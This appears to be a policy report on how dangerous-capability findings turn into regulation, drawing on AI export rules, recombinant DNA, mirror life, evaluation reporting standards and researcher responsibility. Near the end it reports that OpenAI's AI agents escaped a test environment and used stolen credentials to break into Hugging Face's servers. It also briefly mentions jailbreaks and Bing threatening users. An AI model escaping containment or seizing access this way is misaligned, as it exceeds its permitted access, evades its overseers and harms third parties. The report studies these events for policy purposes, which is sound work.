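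Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the older position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule is much better targeted than the June order because it depends on where a customer is based and how much computing the customer receives, both of which a data centre can check. But it gives developers no guidance on when a hosted model like Fable 5 might need a licence.

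### British testers and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable US organisations did get access. British officials feared a wider protectionist trend and thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration.

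The connection with the June order is plausible but unproven. The Next Web and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mention the order as background, but neither presents it as the cause. Anthropic had not explained its decision. A general American policy against foreign testers seems unlikely, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The EU's cybersecurity agency also began testing the older Mythos 5 at about this time, after months of talks.

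If the order did make Anthropic more cautious about foreign access, it may have weakened safety testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. In April, the British institute's staff had found that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete their 32-step simulated attack on a computer network.

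### China's draft export list

China took a different approach in October 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore need permission to install a listed model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to run the model on servers in China and let the same customer use it online.

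This rule is easier to follow than the one in Lutnick's first letter, because a company knows where it installs its models but often doesn't know the nationality of the people using them. Under a similar rule in June, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for everyone. But the rule would have done nothing to stop a foreign attacker from using the model over the internet, which was the danger that worried US officials. Preventing that would have been left to Anthropic's filters.

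## Warnings that came with their own limits: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In most of the cases so far, researchers reported a danger and officials then decided how broad the restriction would be. But biologists studying recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and others studying mirror-image molecules in the 2020s, proposed restrictions themselves and named the work to be covered. Both groups warned of harm that nobody had yet seen.

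### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg put off the experiment.

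Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such work. Worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

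- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked scientists to pause some experiments voluntarily, but only to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. It described its concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and called for an international conference and NIH guidelines. Scientists generally observed the pause. Unlike the flu researchers' moratorium of 2012, it began before anyone had done the most worrying experiments.

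### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. These precautions included physical ones, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, above all the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. But the participants wanted to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

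NIH turned this into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976. Its guidelines had four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned a short list of experiments. Since nobody had measured the dangers, NIH had to use proxies. For example, DNA from primates needed stricter containment than DNA from cold-blooded animals, on the theory that it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people.

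The rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a military research site in England to find a laboratory with the highest level of containment. A rival team in California faced lighter rules because it built the gene from chemicals, and it was the first to get bacteria to make human insulin.

NIH relaxed the guidelines in late 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments were exempt. This took far less time than removing harmless agents from the pathogen list. NIH did not wait for complete evidence before the first change. Tests had already shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 NIH scientists reported putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, and in most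 tests did not infect the mice at all. NIH could also act without Congress, which had considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This probably made it possible to reach agreement in four days, but the omission of weapons looks serious in hindsight. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics, a version of the first experiment on Berg's list. A voluntary pause could not have stopped that programme. But the guidelines were designed to prevent accidents, and using weakened bacteria in research does not protect against someone who deliberately makes dangerous ones.

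The other common criticism is that scientists with a stake in restarting their own research set the terms. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they had been making public policy in private. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local residents heard months of evidence and recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. Kennedy's complaint about the process was fair, but in Cambridge at least, a wider group settled on nearly the same restrictions as the scientists had.

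### Mirror molecules and mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can make the opposite versions, which are useful because the body's enzymes fit them badly. Zhu (2025), in a *Nature* comment, explains that mirror-image drugs last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune reaction. Dozens are in development for cancer and other diseases.

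A mirror drug cannot reproduce, but a bacterium built entirely from mirror molecules could. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. Their argument has several steps:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, the immune system has trouble cutting up mirror proteins, which it normally has to do before it can learn to attack a microbe. Mirror proteins also do not reliably trigger antibodies.
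2. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak through the gut, lungs and skin, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply in the body.
3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them.
4. Some nutrients have no handedness. *E. coli* can grow on these alone, so a mirror version could too.

The fourth step addresses the obvious objection that mirror bacteria would starve because they couldn't use most of the nutrients around them. Adamala and colleagues concede that mirror bacteria would be worse at using many nutrients, but think their lack of natural enemies might outweigh this. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems. Nobody has made one, so all of this is inferred from how mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria behave.

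The paper had 38 authors in nine countries and came with a 300-page technical report, according to JCVI, the institute founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, a co-author. Others included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Thomas Inglesby, who had helped to estimate the risk of the bird flu experiments. Some authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Their warning is more credible because they were asking to close off their own research.

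| Work | What Adamala and colleagues recommended |
|---|---|
| Research intended to create mirror bacteria | Do not permit or fund it |
| A full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell | Prevent anyone from producing it |
| Sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring them |
| Mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for other purposes | No new restrictions |
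| Synthetic-cell research that does not directly enable a mirror bacterium | Continue |
| Studies of how mirror molecules affect the immune system | Consider, without making mirror bacteria or their key precursors |

Adamala and colleagues rejected containment, the main safeguard adopted at Asilomar in 1975. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient not found in nature, but the group argued that someone could later remove that dependence fairly easily. They were considering deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so they asked for a prohibition.

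### The response in 2025 and 2026

The first endorsement came in February 2025 at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, where 96 biotechnology specialists signed a statement against creating mirror life. A June conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris reached the same conclusion. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Several private funders, including the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work intended to create such organisms. In February 2026 a Chinese and an American policy organisation jointly called for national and international safeguards.

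These endorsements are not all independent of the original warning. James Smith, one of the paper's authors, spoke for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund at a September 2025 workshop that the fund had asked the US National Academies to hold. Eleven of the paper's authors sit on the fund's advisory committee, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and the fund also wrote the press release for the Paris conference. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel held at the World Health Organization, reports that much of the recent campaign has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. These links are not a sign of bad faith, since no industry is behind this danger and someone has to pay for the meetings, but the number of conferences is little evidence that the biology is right.

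Speakers at the National Academies workshop were less unanimous. The published summary lists points made by individual speakers and is not a consensus report. One speaker said significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking. Another thought it was too early to decide how to reduce the risk.

The most concrete government measure is the US research policy of July 2026, which bars federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms". No government had passed a law against creating them, according to the report republished by 虎嗅网 that September.

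### Whether the exception for molecules survived

The main international texts kept the distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. In a brief quoted by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". Germany's biological safety commission said that applied research on mirror molecules should continue. UNESCO's committee also aimed its moratorium at mirror organisms.

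The US policy is less clear. It mentions mirror organisms only in two identical footnotes, which explain what it means to make a biological agent more harmful. It does not define a mirror organism or mention mirror molecules. Most drug research should be unaffected, because a mirror protein that harms nobody does not meet the definition of a biological agent. The policy is also narrower than the scientists' proposal, since it does not mention a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But work that "could potentially result in" a banned outcome needs outside review, and without an explicit exemption, a cautious university might decide that this includes the more ambitious work on mirror molecules.

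Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, dropped the distinction. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UKRI added "mirror biology" to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The term covers a mirror painkiller as well as a mirror bacterium. The guidance bans nothing, so the immediate harm is small, but a chemist applying for a grant may now have to explain why the project is not dangerous.

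Press accounts varied more. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* kept the US policy's wording, "mirror organisms", while 虎嗅网 said the policy banned funding for mirror-life "research", which would include the immune-system studies that Adamala and colleagues suggested. AAI (2025), the US immunologists' association, made the same change in a headline about members "Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research", though one of those members had co-written the paper. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, described scientists making life's mirror-image building blocks and then whole organisms, and said that some wanted to ban or heavily restrict "such research".

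The introduction to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) went furthest, claiming that "messing with mirror molecules could threaten all life". In the article itself, Ireland explains that mirror molecules could lead to better medicines. As with the health studies described earlier, the headline and summary left out a limit stated in the full text. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the RAND Corporation, Glickstein (2026) tries to give officials an accurate common starting point before they write more rules.

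### Is the warning premature, or the line in the wrong place?

Ting Zhu, who runs a laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou, has made the fullest case against early restrictions. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported by September 2025. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living cells. If governments restricted basic research for a danger this remote, Zhu argues, they would have to do the same across much of science.

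Zhu also questions the biology. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. The immune system might therefore react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than experiments with single mirror proteins suggest. This is a good reason to do more experiments, and Adamala and colleagues had suggested similar ones, but it is a weaker reason to build the organism, because a mistake could be irreversible.

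Part of Zhu's argument opposes a broader restriction than the one in *Science*. The comment's title asks whether research on "mirror-image molecular biology" should stop, but Adamala and colleagues had said that most of it should not. Zhu may still be right to worry about what funders and officials will do, and UKRI's wording gives that worry some support.

The main disagreement is about the work between a single molecule and a whole cell, especially work on the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. It could produce large numbers of mirror peptides (short protein chains) to test as drugs, which chemists now make slowly, step by step. It could also help supply the parts of a mirror bacterium. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Ellington said that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line, which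 would be a stricter limit than Adamala and colleagues had spelled out. Zhu replies in effect that the simplified version could make only peptides and small proteins of about 300 amino acids, and others at the workshop thought that large technical obstacles would remain.

Zhu proposes deciding on rules only after someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to make, Zhu expects there would still be time. But laboratories would keep improving mirror components in the meantime. Adamala and colleagues think that once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, they could assemble mirror parts in the same way. The gap between the two achievements might then be short, and the US government needed more than three years just to replace its 2014 funding pause.

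### Why a narrow line was possible

As of January 2026, no researcher was known to be trying to make mirror bacteria, so a ban on creating them would not deprive anyone of a current project, product or customer. Under the hypothetical rule described earlier, C is therefore close to zero, and even a small chance of catastrophe justifies the ban. Mirror molecules, by contrast, have scientists and drug companies to defend them, which helps explain why most official texts protect them.

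Time also helped with mirror life, because the first mirror bacterium is estimated to be 10 to 30 years away, which left room for conferences and arguments over definitions. Anthropic, by contrast, had one afternoon in June 2026. But a long lead time cannot be essential, because Berg's group set its narrow limits when the experiments were perhaps months away. It could do so because few laboratories had the method and most American ones depended on NIH funding. These conditions did not last. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies.

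Mirror-life research has the same weakness on an international scale. Someone at the Geneva panel asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to account if only twelve countries could afford the work and those twelve set the red lines. Two panellists said the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, lasted because its benefits were widely shared. Countries could share the benefits of mirror drugs too, but a laboratory with a working mirror ribosome would have much more to give up than anyone does today.

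## What researchers owe when they report a dangerous capability

Berg's group in 1974 and the mirror-life biologists in 2024 both said which work should stop and which should continue. Reports on AI models more often give a score and a risk level, and leave officials to decide how to respond. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have proposed several voluntary standards for what these reports should contain.

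### What a warning should contain

A model's test score means little without a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to compare the model with human experts or explain why they can't. It also asks them to report who the experts were, how much time they had and what tools they could use. Experts who are rushed or badly paid may do poorly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

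Leaving out the baseline can also hide a danger. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was worrying. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added experts' scores to Google's results. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

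Officials also need to know how much a score could vary by chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. A law with a threshold of 85% would restrict the rival but not the first model, perhaps only because of which questions the testers picked.

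Testers should report results with the model's safeguards on and off. A test without safeguards shows roughly what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a jailbreak, while a test with them shows what an ordinary user can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result can mislead on its own and that having both helps identify a remedy.

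| | Refuses dangerous requests | Complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous without safeguards | Offer it only through the company's servers, and protect the weights | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |
| Not dangerous without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Probably safe for now, but fix the safeguards before releasing a stronger model |

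*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the team's summary of this work, applies the idea to four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on questions about hazardous chemistry. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the requests that the team had worded as a weapon-maker might, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. An official who saw only the chemistry scores would have treated the two models alike. The team had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it kept the chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. The comparison shows why reporting both results matters, but it was not a full safety test.

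A report should also say what its result does not show. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a hacking test can understate a model's ability or overstate it, for example if the model saw the questions during training. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and ideally to register this with an outside body before testing. This prevents a developer from quietly moving the threshold after seeing the score.

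Neither STREAM nor the Canadian guide calls for testers to name the narrowest remedy that would work. The earlier cases suggest that testers should, because officials in a hurry tend to use whatever proposal already exists. Testers may know little about law, but they know which part of a system failed, so they can at least say which restrictions would not reduce the danger.

Finally, testers have to decide whom to tell first. The Canadian guide distinguishes between developers, who may need details of a weakness to repair it; trusted bodies, such as government testing institutes; and the public, who should learn enough to understand the result but not enough to repeat an attack. It doesn't set an order for telling them. Amazon followed the usual practice in computer security by telling the maker of Fable 5 first, but its chief executive also told the Treasury secretary within days. Going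 to the government early is easier to defend when the maker refuses to act or other people are already in danger.

### How well developers report

STREAM's 28 criteria measure how clearly a developer describes a test, not how good the test was. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. Of 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and saying what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

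Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers ran the harder format they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The circumstances of a test matter too, such as who paid for it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this information and grades 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each part of it. The reports averaged 1.30 for stating their limitations and 1.25 for saying what they had tested, but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for explaining how the testers were chosen and paid. An official could not have learned from most of these reports whether the testers had a reason to want a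 particular result.

Reporting is also poor for uplift studies, for which STREAM gives only preliminary advice. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only two, by RAND and OpenAI, gave both the number of participants and a figure for uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues also want every study to test the model alone, so that readers can see whether the person added anything or just passed on the model's answer.

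*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for these trials and notes that "uplift" has no settled meaning. RAND uses it to mean any improvement in people's performance when they use AI. Britain's AI institute uses it to mean help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it to mean a model's improvement over an earlier version. A minister who reads that "uplift doubled" therefore needs to ask what the tester was measuring.

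The experts also disagree about how strong the evidence should be. The 2026 guidelines accept a new claim only if, were AI to have no effect, a result at least as strong as the one observed would turn up in no more than one trial in 200. Vaccaro and colleagues, who worry more about missed dangers, accept the usual one in 20 but want a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter.

A trial can meet both standards if it is large enough. The number of participants it needs is proportional to (a + b)², where a rises as the threshold for false alarms gets stricter and b rises with the chance of detecting a real effect:

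- Usual threshold, 80% chance of detection: (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.8
- Strict threshold, 95% chance of detection: (2.81 + 1.64)² ≈ 19.8

Meeting both demands would therefore take about two and a half times as many people as a conventional trial. Few teams could afford that, since the laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and was still too small.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects statistical tests for these studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators did not yet need a single yes-or-no answer. Six months later, the US government made a yes-or-no decision about Fable 5. Detailed description can show which step of a task AI made easier, and therefore what a narrow safeguard should cover, but it can't show an official how large the effect is.

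Government standards leave out some of the hardest questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of government testers, does not cover how to interpret results or test safeguards. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only automated benchmarks. Neither document would have been much help to officials trying to judge a gap in Fable 5's filter. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale meant to help with such judgments.

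### An alarming headline, rewritten

Few officials will read the answers to 28 questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes presenting the same results differently to different kinds of reader, and a version for officials could fit on one page. Suppose a newspaper reports that "AI triples amateurs' success at a key step in making a virus". This is what the invented team behind the result might have sent the government:

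> The trial had 120 adult participants with no laboratory training. Of the 60 who used Model X with its safeguards off, 9 completed an exercise in growing harmless cells, compared with 3 of the 60 who had only the internet. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Experts then chose the 200 most useful questions that participants had asked, all of which Model X had answered with its safeguards off. The public version, which has safeguards on, answered 12 of them, and 30 after specialists had spent 40 hours trying to get around the safeguards. The best model that anyone can already download answered 61. The result does not show that a novice could obtain or grow a dangerous virus, because the team supplied all the materials and tested only one step. The team also did not test trained biologists. The developer should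 keep its present safeguards and should not release the model's weights until the results of a larger trial are reported. A trial of about 460 people would have a 95% chance of detecting a difference as large as this one. The result gives no reason to block other biology questions or to restrict users by nationality. The developer paid for the trial but did not control this statement. It received the full results a week before the government did.

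The headline is correct, since 9 is three times 3. An official who read only the headline might order the developer to take Model X offline. The full statement suggests that this would achieve little, because the public version gives less help than a model people can already download. Releasing the weights would be much more dangerous, and it is the only step that nobody could reverse. The full statement is therefore no weaker than the headline, and it supports a firm restriction on releasing the weights.

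An official could still disagree. If the feared outcome is a pandemic, even a plausible effect of 20 points might justify stronger safeguards before the larger trial's results are available. But the official would have the relevant numbers when making that choice.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and published only a much smaller version. The company said people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment, promised to discuss it again in six months, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also suggested that governments monitor the progress and effects of such systems more systematically. Many headlines reduced this to an AI that was too dangerous to release.

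OpenAI had named specific harms and chosen a remedy that affected only its own product. But it had not measured how much the full model would help a propagandist who could already hire writers, so readers had no baseline. Many machine-learning researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and of preventing outsiders from checking its claims.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had trained a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had found that readers considered the model's text fairly convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

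The prediction was therefore premature for GPT-2, although the nine months of gradual release are a weak test because the delay was meant to reduce misuse. The prediction was more accurate for later models. By the end of 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,000 unreliable sites filled mostly with AI-written articles. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five seemed to have gained much of an audience from using the models, so OpenAI had been right about the kinds of misuse but had less evidence for how much damage they would do.

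No government restricted language models because of GPT-2, and the staged release made outside researchers wait a few months. It also made later warnings easier to dismiss, since sceptics could point to a supposedly dangerous model that turned out to be mostly harmless. OpenAI might have avoided some of this by saying more clearly in 2019 that its main worry was future models.

### Are researchers answerable for what officials do?

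In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts two roles scientists can play in policy. An issue advocate argues for one course of action and so narrows the choices, while an honest broker sets out the available options and what each would do. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which a scientist presents a political preference as if the science required it.

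Naming the narrowest remedy can look like advocacy. A tester can reduce this problem by listing several remedies, explaining what each would prevent and its drawbacks, and stating any preference separately. Pielke thinks a committee can often be a better honest broker because its members can bring different views. A committee is harder to arrange when officials want an answer the same day.

The case for holding researchers responsible starts from the ordinary moral rule that people should take reasonable care to avoid harm they can foresee. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists are not exempt from this rule. After the disputes over bird flu and intrusion software, someone who publishes a frightening claim without stating its limits can foresee that officials may overreact. Fouchier, for instance, could have corrected the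 early reports that his airborne virus killed ferrets.

On the other hand, officials make their own decisions and have their own experts. Amazon's researchers did not choose a rule based on nationality, and it would be unfair to blame them for it. Researchers who adjust their findings to get the right reaction also become less useful, because nobody can tell how much they have adjusted. If researchers are responsible for an excessive ban, they are also responsible for an attack that follows a warning they played down.

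These arguments support a limited responsibility. Researchers control their own wording, and they can speak up when a minister or newspaper gets the result wrong. Choosing words carefully and correcting errors are small burdens compared with the harm of a bad rule. But researchers do not control which law an official uses, and publishing an accurate finding is not wrong just because someone may misuse it.

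### When caution becomes silence

A researcher who worries about overreaction may go further and say nothing. There is some evidence of this habit in other fields. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underestimate some changes, partly because norms of restraint made them uncomfortable with dramatic conclusions. If AI testers did the same, officials would get warnings late.

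It is still sensible to withhold some details. The Canadian guide advises testers not to publish anything that would help someone misuse a model, such as a working jailbreak. Under STREAM, a developer can report the result publicly but show the sensitive details only to an independent body, which confirms in the public report that it has seen them. This works only if the independent body has the time and expertise to check the details and isn't afraid of the developer.

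Stating a finding's limits does much less harm than withholding it. In the study of British university press releases, those with caveats got no less coverage than others, so researchers can be careful and still be heard. Punishment is more likely than caveats to make researchers censor themselves. A scientist who has seen a colleague prosecuted or dismissed after reporting a problem may decide that even a well-worded warning isn't worth the risk.

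### Does a demand for strong evidence delay needed rules?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence favours dangers that are easy to measure or have happened before. AI companies hold much of the other evidence and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. If governments wait for proof of danger before requiring companies to disclose incidents like this, the proof may never appear. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

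The argument depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules that governments could adopt without agreeing on which AI risks are real.

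Casper and colleagues wrote partly in response to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues asked for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the article is wrong. The two groups' views on bans are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

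The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965, when a doctor was still telling Congress to wait for better evidence, many studies had linked smoking with cancer. Nobody had published a controlled study when senators discussed chatbots and biological weapons in 2023. Asking for a baseline in 2023 was not a delaying tactic, even if some of the people asking had money at stake.

Process rules can also cost more than Casper and colleagues suggest. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for registering a large AI model. But the 2002 pathogen law also relied on registration, along with background checks, and laboratories spent heavily to comply. A government can also turn a process into a restriction, as the Commerce Department nearly did with voluntary testing in 2026.

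Casper and colleagues answer the general objection that disclosure can lead to stricter rules by saying that officials would then be acting on evidence. That answer is hard to apply to the Fable 5 order because the government has never published the evidence it acted on. Their argument still strongly supports duties to test and report, but it gives little support to a broad restriction imposed before anyone has compared the model with others. The case for acting early is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible, as with releasing a model's weights.

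### What an employee is free to say

Many of the people who know most about AI dangers work for the companies that build the models. A developer may want to play down a result that would delay a product, or exaggerate one that makes its technology sound powerful. Lawyers also give companies a reason to discourage written warnings. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a possible design fault in an e-mail, because an opposing lawyer could use the e-mail in court. An employee who follows every reporting standard may therefore create the kind of document that this advice warns about.

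Companies also have real secrets to protect. Details of a safeguard can help an attacker, and outside testers would get less access if they or their contacts passed on whatever they learned. But the confidentiality rules that protect these secrets can also hide bad news.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over this conflict. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The company later fired the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report.

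OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what they had shared.

The researchers disputed this in an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals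 had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. Whoever is right, other employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may avoid conversations with evaluators that the company would have allowed, much as laboratories drop experiments that a vague rule might cover. OpenAI could reduce this harm by explaining what staff may share with an evaluator it has hired, without publishing the details of the case.

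Legal protection for people who report AI dangers is patchy. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and credited only China and the European Union with the kind of whistleblower protections they wanted for AI. California's SB 53 has since added protection for employees responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those it protects, even when the developer has asked them to investigate.
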